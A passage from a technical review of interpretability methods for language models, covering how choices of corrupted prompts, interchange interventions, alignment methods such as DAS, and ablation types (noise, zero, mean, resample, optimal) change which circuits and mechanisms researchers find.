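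Wong and colleagues then patched the residual stream at the line breaks after the correct option and the option it had swapped with. Because the letters and colours no longer lined up, they had to choose whether to patch each clean activation into the line with the same colour or the line with the same letter. The table shows how much of the clean answer's logit each patch restored, where 1 is full recovery.

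| Model | Lines matched by | Letters swapped | Colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Colour | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Letter | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | Colour | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | Letter | 0.72 | 0.91 |

After a letter swap, both ways of matching the lines work about equally well. After a colour swap, matching by letter mostly fails in Llama but is the better choice in Qwen. A study of Llama that used only letter swaps would have wrongly suggested that these activations transfer well between any two lines with the same letter.

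Wong and colleagues suggest that Llama's activations at the line breaks depend heavily on the option's content and so fit badly on a line with a different colour. That can't be the whole explanation, because matching by letter after a letter swap also puts the activation on a line with a different colour, yet it restored 0.94.

Patching only one direction of the residual stream, which a linear classifier had learned to associate with correct options, gave a more consistent result. Matching by letter then restored 0.87 after letter swaps and 0.75 after colour swaps in Llama, and 0.45 and 0.38 in Qwen. Matching by colour restored nothing in any of the four cases. So the signal that an option is correct seems to be tied to the letter, while the full activation also holds a lot of information about the content.

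Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option by its content and then find its letter. Classifiers could read the position of the winning content just after the last option, but could read the letter only close to the answer. The patching evidence for the early choice is weaker, because patching the directions these classifiers used had a negligible effect at the end of the options and a large effect only at the final token before the answer. The information is present early, but the experiment doesn't show that the model uses it in that form.

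### Swapping the word, the letter or both

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied how models count letters, using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They corrupted each prompt in three ways:

| What changes | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The number of a's in apple is | 1 |
| Word | The number of a's in ada is | 2 |
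| Letter | The number of p's in apple is | 2 |
| Both | The number of p's in ada is | 0 |

The letter always comes before the word in these prompts. A word swap therefore leaves every activation at the letter unchanged, and patching there does nothing. A letter swap can also change the activations at the word, since heads at the word can attend to the letter. If a model had one head that fetched the letter and another that fetched the word, comparing the two swaps should help distinguish them.

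Datta and colleagues found no such heads under any of the three swaps. Mild effects, below 5%, were scattered over many attention layers, and no head had an attention pattern that clearly linked the word or the letter to the final token. Their averages gave extra weight to large effects, so a strong specialised head should have stood out. The clearest exception was head 32.4, a late head in Qwen 2.5 3B, where patching in the clean activation made the correct count score 10 to 15% worse.

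A null result from three swaps is better evidence than one from a single swap, because a component that one swap misses may show up under another. But the models in this study could barely do the task. Most scored close to the 33% expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3, and Qwen 2.5 3B answered "1" almost every time. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model favoured the right count on the clean prompt and the corruption lowered its score by more than 0.5. A model that nearly always answers "1" would still pass the first check on many prompts just because the answer is 1.

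Datta and colleagues think the models do work out the count and then suppress it in the last layers. In support, linear classifiers could predict the count from the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers. A simpler explanation may be that the models mostly guess, so there is little routing to find. Patching alone can't show which account is right.

### Narrow swaps, wide swaps and several at once

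Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow swaps for exploring a model and wide ones for confirming a circuit. A narrow swap changes one variable, so any component that patching identifies is related to that variable. After a wide swap, such as replacing all three names, an identified head might be responding to a particular name, to its position, or to the missing repetition.

To confirm a circuit, researchers corrupt everything outside it and check that the model still shows the behaviour. This test is too easy to pass when the swap is narrow. If the corrupted prompt changes only the second "John", every component at the earlier tokens has the same activation in both runs, so corrupting it changes nothing. A proposed circuit could leave out the previous token heads at those tokens and still pass. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that confirmation prompts should change every variable in the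 hypothesis. Even the widest swap in their table changes only the names, so it can't test whether a circuit includes the components that detect that a name should come next.

Running several narrow swaps side by side avoids some of the ambiguity of a wide one. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, did this with four language models that solve logic puzzles step by step. Each prompt contains facts, rules and worked examples, and at each step the model has to choose which premises to use and which rule to apply. The researchers made four kinds of corrupted prompt:

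| What they changed | Decision they measured |
|---|---|
| A fact | Which premise to use next |
| The conditions of two rules | Whether to stop adding premises |
| The condition of one rule | Which rule to apply |
| The search order in the worked examples | Which premise to use next |

Changing a fact and changing the search order both affect the choice of premise, but the heads that responded to the search order were mostly in earlier layers than those that selected a premise from the facts. The rule swap gave the most concentrated result. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points.

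Nguyen and colleagues named each head's role after the swap that revealed it and the position where they patched it. For example, they called a head a "read fact" head if patching it at the changed fact restored the answer. In Llama, they gave heads 10.1, 10.2 and 11.12 three such labels each, for reading facts, rules and the conditions of rules. If they had swapped only facts, all three heads would have seemed to read only facts. These heads may instead carry forward whatever part of the puzzle is relevant.

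The choice of swap doesn't always matter this much. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied models that read proteins as sequences of amino acids and fill in a hidden one. When a protein contains two copies of a segment, the model can identify a hidden amino acid in one copy by looking at the other. Their main corruption replaced every amino acid in the other copy with the one most readily substituted for it in evolution. When they compared four types of corruption on one model, ESM-3, the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism they inferred from it. This is probably because any useful corruption for this task has to disturb the match between the two copies, so all four types trace much the same mechanism.

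Researchers can also test a circuit they have found with swaps that should not change the answer. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, provides both kinds of swap. To find a circuit, it can replace a named person or place with another of the same type, which changes the answer. To test the circuit, it can add a distracting detail that does not change the answer, and the circuit's causal effect should remain. If the effect disappears, the circuit probably depends on some detail of wording that the original pairs shared.

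## Choosing input pairs to test a hypothesised algorithm

To find out what a model does with the information patching locates, researchers can write down an algorithm that might explain the behaviour and test it with interchange interventions. The output the algorithm predicts after an interchange is often not the correct answer for either the base or the source, as with 12 in the example of the network that adds three numbers.

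### The interchange intervention

The hypothesised algorithm is a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. The experimenter intervenes on a variable by replacing its function with a fixed value, and the variables that depend on it change accordingly.

An interchange intervention needs four things:

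- a base input b, on which the algorithm and the network both run
- a source input s, which supplies the new value
- the causal model H, with the variable X that the experimenter wants to test
- an alignment, which specifies the features Π of the network's activations that are supposed to stand for X

The experimenter makes the same change in the algorithm and in the network N:

H[X ← X(s)](b) = the algorithm's output on b when X has the value it takes on s

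N[Π ← Π(s)](b) = the network's output on b when Π has the values it takes on s

The hypothesis passes on this pair if the two outputs are the same.

The features can be a whole activation, as in ordinary patching, or part of one. Mueller and colleagues pass the activation through an invertible function, replace some of the output numbers with those the same function gives for the source activation, and apply the inverse. The alignment can also use a different token for each prompt, such as the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

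*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates alignment with a small hand-built network for the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two neurons compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers for the first two objects. If one neuron is zero, that shows only that one number isn't larger than the other, but both neurons are zero exactly when the objects are equal. The variable "the first pair matches" therefore aligns with the two neurons together.

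If the algorithm and the network agree under every such intervention, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out most of the detail but still predicts correctly what happens when someone changes an intermediate step. Trained networks rarely agree with an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the outputs match:

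IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ H[X ← X(s)](b) = N[Π ← Π(s)](b) ]

The sum runs over all pairs (b, s) in the test set D, and 1[…] equals 1 if the outputs are the same and 0 if they differ.

### Changing the carry in 17 + 25

Mueller and colleagues tested whether language models add two-digit numbers by the method taught in schools. In their causal model, a carry variable is 1 when the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm adds the carry to the tens digits.

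1. Base: 17 + 25. The ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Source: 30 + 47. The ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 77.
3. Algorithm: run it on 17 + 25 with the carry set to 0. The tens digits now give 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the prediction is 32.
4. Network: run it on 17 + 25 with the aligned features set to their values from 30 + 47, and check whether it outputs 32.

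The network can't produce 32 by giving the correct answer to either sum. Other hypotheses about the swapped features also predict different numbers:

| What the swapped features hold | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 42 |
| The carry | 32 |
| The sum of the ones digits | 37 |
| The ones digit of the answer | 47 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 72 |
| The second number | 64 |
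| The whole answer | 77 |

An output of 32 is therefore evidence against six alternatives. A plain patching score counts any move away from 42 as an effect, so most of these alternatives would look alike.

Other hypotheses can still fit this result. Suppose the model carried only when the ones digits add up to more than 10. This wrong rule also predicts 32 here. To rule it out, the experimenter needs a source whose ones digits add up to exactly 10, such as 17 + 23. The correct rule gives a carry of 1 for that source, so the answer should stay at 42, while the wrong rule predicts 32. The swapped features might also just lower any answer by ten, without the network ever using them as a carry in normal operation. A match shows that changing these features is enough to change the answer as the algorithm predicts, but not that the network needs them or computes the carry the way the algorithm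 does.

### Pairs on which the hypotheses disagree

Even high accuracy can't distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same output for every pair in the test set. Mueller and colleagues faced this problem with multiple-choice questions. Their algorithm finds the position of the correct option (first to fourth) and then looks up the letter at that position. At a given layer, the network might hold the position or already hold the letter.

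Suppose that in the base the options are A to D and the correct one is D, in fourth place. The experimenter can change the position of the correct option in the source, the letters, or both:

| Source | Correct option in the source | Output if features hold nothing relevant | If they hold the position | If they hold the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New position, same letters | B, second | D | B | B |
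| Same position, new letters | W, fourth | D | D | W |
| New position and new letters | R, second | D | B | R |

The predictions for a stored position, a stored letter and a patch that does nothing all differ only when the position and the letters change together. Changing only the position gives the same prediction for a stored position and a stored letter. Changing only the letters separates those two, but a stored position then gives the same prediction as a patch that does nothing.

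Random sampling from an ordinary set of multiple-choice questions would never produce such a pair, because all the questions label their options A to D. Copying "second" and copying "B" therefore always give the same answer. Researchers could test thousands of random pairs and find an accuracy near 100% without learning which of the two variables they had found.

Random pairs are a weak test of an addition algorithm because the carries in two random sums are equal about half the time. For those pairs, the algorithm predicts that patching the carry won't change the output, so a patch with no effect counts as correct. Mueller and colleagues therefore generated half of their addition pairs at random and designed the other half so that the output always has to change.

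Even a designed pair can fail to separate hypotheses. The example they print has 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the source. The base answer is 92, and removing the carry makes it 82. But 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71, so copying the whole answer passes the test as well. (The paper describes these pairs as leaving the carry unchanged, but in this example it goes from 1 to 0.)

Some tests also need input pairs for which the intervention should leave the answer unchanged. For questions about cities, Mueller and colleagues hypothesised that a model stores a city's country, continent and language as separate variables. Swapping the country features should then change the answer to a question about the country but not the answer to one about the language. Half of their base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half ask about another one. Copying the whole activation does badly on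 this test because it replaces all the attributes at once.

They used the same approach to separate names from positions in IOI. Their source prompts swap the names of the subject and indirect object, their positions, or both, and they patch activations from these prompts into the four S-inhibition heads. When they assigned one variable to each head, the best assignment was the subject's position for heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and the subject's name for head 8.10.

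The score for this task was the squared error in predicting a logit difference, rather than IIA. The best method had mean squared errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for whole heads. An error of 2.20 means missing by about 1.5 logits, which is large compared with the average difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured on their own IOI sentences. The two variables seem separable, but the algorithm predicts the size of the effect only roughly.

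### Building pairs for sequence copying

When an algorithm has many variables of the same kind, it can be easier to start from the desired output and work backwards. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) did this in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, for recurrent networks that read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. These networks read one symbol at a time and keep everything they remember in a single vector. The researchers first hypothesised that each position in the sequence has its own subspace, or set of directions, in that vector.

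1. Draw a target sequence, such as b d a c.
2. Select positions at random, each with a 50% chance. Suppose these are positions 1 and 3.
3. Make the base by replacing the symbols at those positions with random ones: X d Y c.
4. Make the source by replacing the symbols at all the other positions: b 4 a 1.
5. Run the network on the base, with the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 set to their values from the source. It should then repeat b d a c.

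Neither input contains the target, so the network can only produce it by combining the two.

Csordás and colleagues needed different pairs to test a rival hypothesis, that the network stores bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring symbols. Under this hypothesis, replacing one symbol means replacing both bigrams that contain it. If the symbol had different neighbours in the source, the swapped bigrams would bring those neighbours into the base and contradict the rest of it. The source therefore has to match the base on either side of the replaced symbol. The researchers also replaced only one symbol at a time, because replacing several would overwrite most of the stored bigrams and make the test too easy.

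The table shows how often the interventions produced the predicted sequence:

| Size of the vector | One subspace per position | One subspace per bigram | One magnitude per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

All of these networks got at least 95% of sequences correct. The small ones evidently do this without a subspace for each position or bigram. To check that their search wasn't simply failing on small networks, Csordás and colleagues ran it on similar ones that don't receive their own outputs as input, and it succeeded.

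The last column reports a test of the idea that the network stores every symbol along the same directions and marks its position by magnitude, with later symbols at smaller scales. The researchers changed a symbol by adding a scaled difference between two learned vectors, which they show is equivalent to an interchange intervention. This intervention worked about as well in the largest networks, which do have separate subspaces. They suspect this is because learned scaling factors can imitate those subspaces closely enough. At least two different descriptions therefore pass the test in the large networks, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

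### Taking values from several sources

An algorithm with several intermediate variables also predicts how they combine. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the general procedure, which is to choose a set of variables, draw a separate source for each, and insert all the values into one base run. In hierarchical equality, one source could supply "the first pair matches" and another "the second pair matches". The network should give the answer for that combination, even though none of the three inputs contains it.

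Such tests can reveal whether swapping one variable disturbs another, but they need a suitable mix of sources. If both variables in hierarchical equality change, the predicted answer stays the same, so a patch with no effect would pass. The test set therefore also needs cases where only one variable changes. Random sampling will almost never produce these cases, because the objects are lists of random decimals and two of them are practically never equal, so the experimenter has to create the matching pairs deliberately.

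*Causal Abstraction* extends the definition to values from a run that already contains an interchange intervention. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit, is an example.

### Learning which directions to swap

Trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also carries other information. Swapping whole neurons then replaces too much or too little. Distributed alignment search (DAS) deals with this by learning a subspace to swap. If the subspace is a single direction u of length 1, the patched activation is

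h′ = h(b) + (u · h(s) − u · h(b)) u

Suppose the variable is stored in the sum of an activation's two numbers. The base activation is (3, 1) and the source activation is (1, 5). Swapping along the diagonal gives (4, 2), which has the source's sum, 6, and keeps the base's difference, 2. Swapping either neuron alone would change both the sum and the difference.

To find the subspace, the experimenter fixes the number of directions and starts with random ones at right angles to each other. Running the hypothesised algorithm on each training pair gives the correct output after the swap. Gradient descent adjusts the directions, but not the network, until the patched network's outputs match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The experimenter then measures the final accuracy on pairs kept out of training. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that, for a network trained on hierarchical equality,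 earlier work found no good alignment with sets of neurons but found one after rotating the activations this way.

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four baselines. Three of them learn which features to swap from a ready-made list: the individual neurons, the principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few active features from a large dictionary. The fourth swaps the whole vector. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

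| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Position of the answer | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
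| Language of a city | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Carry in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the highest average in every row, but it also has the advantage of being the only method that uses the algorithm's predictions to build its features. Scores from the best layer can be misleading, as the results for the letter show. Late in the network, the whole vector contains the answer, so copying all of it scores 100% without isolating anything.

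The carry results are weak. A patch with no effect would score about 25%, because it would get half of the random pairs right and none of the designed ones. If the designed pairs are all like 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, copying the whole answer would score about 50%, which would make the 65% score less impressive. In Gemma 2 2B, which splits numbers into digits, no method scored above what Mueller and colleagues count as chance. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that swapping along linear directions can't capture.

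### Can a flexible alignment match any algorithm?

If straight directions miss some variables, an obvious remedy is a more flexible alignment. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. One team added non-linear functions to DAS training. In Llama, average accuracy rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. Gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions. For the carry, the team's simpler method scored 53%, no better than ordinary DAS.

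These gains may arise because the network stores the variables in a way that DAS can't find, or because the new alignment computes the variables itself. Arad and colleagues warn that researchers need more controls to tell these explanations apart.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the second possibility has no limit in principle. If the alignment can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. Their theorem covers the kind of intervention that researchers use in practice, where all the values come from real inputs, and it rests on five assumptions:

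- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some activation in every layer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, an activation that is unique to its input contains all the information the algorithm needs, so a flexible enough function can compute the algorithm's variables from it. After the experimenter swaps one variable, the function can convert the result into an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer, regardless of how the network itself solves the task.

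The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for IOI that checks which of the two names repeats. A non-linear alignment reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, a large enough alignment was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. An untrained model has no algorithm for IOI to find, so the alignment must have supplied the algorithm.

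An alignment that has merely learned the answers arguably shouldn't work on new material. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this. Their non-linear alignment had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that didn't occur in training. But it did well on new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models. So an ordinary held-out test set is too weak a check, and the test pairs also need new vocabulary.

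In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They keep a minimal sense of "implements" in which every such network implements every such algorithm, because the alignment does give the experimenter control over the output. But they deny that every implementation makes a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in new situations. For example, if a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by comparing the two relations, the same method should carry over to arrows pointing up or down. An alignment that has little to do with how the network works is unlikely to support such predictions. They cite evidence that variables found with linear alignments help predict how models handle variants of a task, such as a question about prices in an unfamiliar currency.

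This position is sensible, but holding it means accepting the main point, that high accuracy on the original pairs no longer shows which algorithm explains the network's behaviour. The evidence has to come from further tests.

Another reply is to allow only linear alignments, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear alignment's accuracy came close to 100% only at the end of training and roughly followed the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively reassuring but say they can't formally justify preferring linear alignments. The linear alignment was sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so it may also have learned part of the task. The restriction also has the drawback of ruling out the magnitude-based storage in the small recurrent networks.

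Linear alignments can have the problem too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed for the carry in *Parasite Features*. They let the alignment stretch and skew two of the rotated directions in Llama 3.1 8B, and this small change was enough to control the carry, which rotation alone had failed to do. Yet when they removed those two directions from the model, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the swap probably works through a pathway that the model barely uses for adding. This is strong evidence but not proof, because other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss. The same kind of alignment could also use the carry to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

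## Swapped tokens compared with noise, zeros and averages

Some tasks have no natural token to swap in. Without a second prompt, researchers can instead add noise to the input, or replace a component's activation with zeros or an average. These methods remove different information, so they often identify different components as important.

### What each method removes and keeps

To corrupt a prompt with Gaussian noise, the experimenter adds a random number to each entry in the embeddings of the key tokens, such as those of "Eiffel Tower", and then runs the model. Zhang and Nanda follow Meng and colleagues in giving these numbers a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The noise then makes up about nine tenths of the variance in the altered embedding, so most of the information about the token disappears but a trace remains. The other tokens keep their embeddings, which still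 indicate that the sentence is in English and asks for a city. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with only slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still complete the prompt correctly.

The other methods act on a component's activation. Suppose a head outputs a single number, which is 11 when the first name in a sentence is the answer and 9 when the second name is. Each case is equally common. The shared 10 makes later layers output a name, and the extra +1 or −1 determines which name. On a prompt where the head outputs 11, the methods replace it with these values:

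| Method | Replacement | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | 10, the average over many prompts | The cue to output a name |
| Resample ablation, random prompt | 9 or 11 | The cue to output a name, plus a random choice of name |
| Resample ablation, paired prompt | 9 | The cue to output a name, plus the opposite choice |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage, probably near 10 | The cue to output a name |

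Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the set of prompts and preserve information that is constant. The effect of either method therefore depends on the prompts. The cue to output a name survives if every prompt is an IOI sentence, but much of it disappears if the average comes from ordinary web text.

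*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement does damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt from later layers, while spoofing gives them false information, which may fit a different prompt or conflict with everything else the model has computed. In the example, replacing 11 with 10 only deletes information, while replacing it with 9 also shifts later layers' output towards the wrong name. This head never outputs zero, so the effect of a zero on later layers is hard to predict.

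Optimal ablation is their attempt to measure deletion alone. For a component A, it uses the constant

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(x, A ← a), M(x) ) ]

where M(x) is the full model's prediction on prompt x, M(x, A ← a) is its prediction when A has the value a, L measures the difference between them, and E averages over the task's prompts. Li and Janson start from the mean and find the constant by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its expected damage is an average of theirs and can't be below the smallest. Any extra damage from such a replacement must therefore come from spoofing.

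On IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP layer did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as random resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. It did 89% as much damage as using a paired prompt, which in this test was the same sentence with three new names. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the paired-prompt ranking, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

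These results support using paired prompts where they exist. But a paired prompt shares most of its content with the original, so the replacement may still carry information that helps with the task. Optimal ablation removes that information too, by replacing the component's output with the best constant. However, if a component outputs the same thing on every prompt, the best constant is that output, so the component's measured importance is zero even if the model can't work without it.

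### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda compared noise and swaps on their pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted the subject, such as the landmark, and then restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, much as Meng and colleagues had found, but the peak was barely visible with swaps. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. This contrast did not depend on the score and also appeared in the smaller GPT-2 large.

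The peak also depends on restoring several layers at once. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time, they saw a weak peak in the middle layers or none, with either kind of corruption. With noise, restoring 3, 5 or 10 layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers individually. The evidence that factual recall is concentrated in the middle MLP layers therefore depends heavily on the original method's choices to corrupt with noise and to restore several layers at once.

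Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results under noise are illusory. One possible reason for the higher peak is that noise destroys information that a swap leaves intact. After a swap from the Eiffel Tower to Kinkakuji Temple, the prompt still names a famous building. Noise may remove even that information, so restoring the clean activations recovers more of what was lost.

Noise doesn't always give the sharper picture of factual recall, however. Li and Janson repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject's embeddings with a learned constant. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% on the clean prompts, 12.3% under noise and 8.7% with the constant, so the noise had left more usable information behind. They then restored five attention layers at a time at the prompt's last token:

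| Layers restored | Lost probability recovered, noise | Lost probability recovered, constant |
|---|---|---|
| The best five | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Five centred on layers 15 to 23 (average) | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With the constant, a few late layers had a large effect and most others had little. Noise gave small positive effects to most components.

### Which IOI heads noise finds

Zhang and Nanda also repeated their IOI experiment on the second subject name with noise instead of the swap, using the same threshold for counting a head as found. The table gives results for three scores because the choice of score also affects which heads stand out. KL divergence measures the difference between two full sets of output probabilities.

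| Score | Heads found with swaps | Heads found with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | The same seven, and 3.0 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7 | 0.10, 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | 0.10, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 |

All these heads belong to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, so both methods find relevant heads. Noise does clearly better on head 3.0, a duplicate token head that the swap misses with every score. Noise removes the repetition, while the swap only changes the repeated name from John to Mary. The swap probably misses the head because it signals a repeat whichever name is repeated.

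The result for head 0.10 is harder to trust. Under noise, restoring the head seemed to hurt the model's performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that the head helps. Zhang and Nanda found that its usual attention from the second "John" to the first mostly vanished under noise. The head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embedding directly, so the noise may have disrupted the head itself.

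Zhang and Nanda then checked the name movers, which on clean prompts gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, the indirect object. After a swap the pattern was the same, with the two names' roles exchanged. Under noise, the heads gave 0.26 to the indirect object and 0.21 to the subject. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the heads' normal mechanism. But a model working normally might also divide its attention between the names if it had no information about which one repeats.

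A second test gives stronger evidence. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovered the whole logit difference (1.04) after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. With noise, the name movers' attention also stayed abnormal. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise also reaches the name movers by routes that restoring the S-inhibition heads doesn't block.

They call this evidence tentative. A useful control would be an ordinary sentence in which no name repeats, such as one with John, Mary and Alice. If restoring the S-inhibition heads worked there, the failure under noise would have to come from the noise, not the missing repetition.

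### Years, Python functions and arithmetic

Zhang and Nanda made the same comparison on other tasks. In one, GPT-2 small had to complete the year in which a war ended. Using the swap to "01" and scoring by logit difference, they found heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4, the first four of which earlier researchers had found with more careful methods. With noise, they missed 6.9 and 8.11, found 0.9 and 8.10 instead, and found three more heads that seemed to work against the answer.

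In another task, a four-layer model without MLP layers had to name the third argument in the description of a Python function. With the logit difference, noise again gave messier results and picked out several heads that the swap didn't. But both methods found heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last token with all three scores. These heads move the argument's name to the output, so a strong enough effect can show up however the experimenter corrupts the prompt.

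In factual recall, noise gave a sharper peak than swapped tokens, but Zhang and Nanda found the reverse for some arithmetic. They gave GPT-J two solved problems and a third to complete, corrupted the two numbers in the third, and restored single MLP layers at the last token. For addition and subtraction, swapping in other random numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. A sharper peak is therefore poor evidence that a method is right.

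"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends swapping tokens whenever possible instead of adding noise to their embeddings, mainly because the model never saw such noise in training. The largest model tested had 6 billion parameters, and the experiments only patched clean activations into corrupted runs.

### How the replacement value changes a circuit's score

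Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% for the IOI circuit depends on how they tested it. They replaced the outputs of whole heads with averages, except at the token positions where their circuit uses those heads. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components (edges) instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
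| Use values from single three-name sentences instead of averages | Lower, though the drop was statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Ignore token positions | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |

When a researcher ablates an edge, only the component at the receiving end gets the replacement value. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and token positions, so ablating edges at specific positions tests their proposal most closely. This gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model does. That suggests some of the removed connections normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Some other versions of the test gave scores below 0%. Miller and colleagues think Wang and colleagues might have settled on a different circuit if they had used another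 test.

Testing edges can also lower the score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence. Keeping every outgoing edge of a circuit's components gave up to 85 percentage points higher accuracy than keeping only the edges the search had selected, so the extra edges evidently contributed much of the accuracy. The two studies' results differ in direction partly because they use different scores. Extra edges that oppose the right answer can reduce a logit difference without changing which answer ranks first.

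Replacement values matter most when the circuit is small and the test ablates nearly everything else. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, used values from corrupted prompts to find and test its circuits. When it used averages instead, accuracy on the Python task fell to 0.00 for the circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, but was still 0.92 for the one in Llama 3.2 1B. Circuits that stayed accurate when the replacement values changed generally kept most of the model's edges.

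Zero ablation tends to require larger circuits than mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both methods for cutting a model down to one task. Zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance, probably because later layers depend on a component's usual output.

The choice of replacement value matters less when researchers remove the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed the circuit for each of six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, then measured the drop in accuracy on the same task or another. Across 180 such combinations, the drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. This may be because the circuits contained many whole MLP layers, and removing those does a lot of damage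 whatever replaces them. When they removed individual neurons, the correlation was lower, at 0.80 to 0.86 depending on how they had chosen the neurons.

### A small network with two correct circuits

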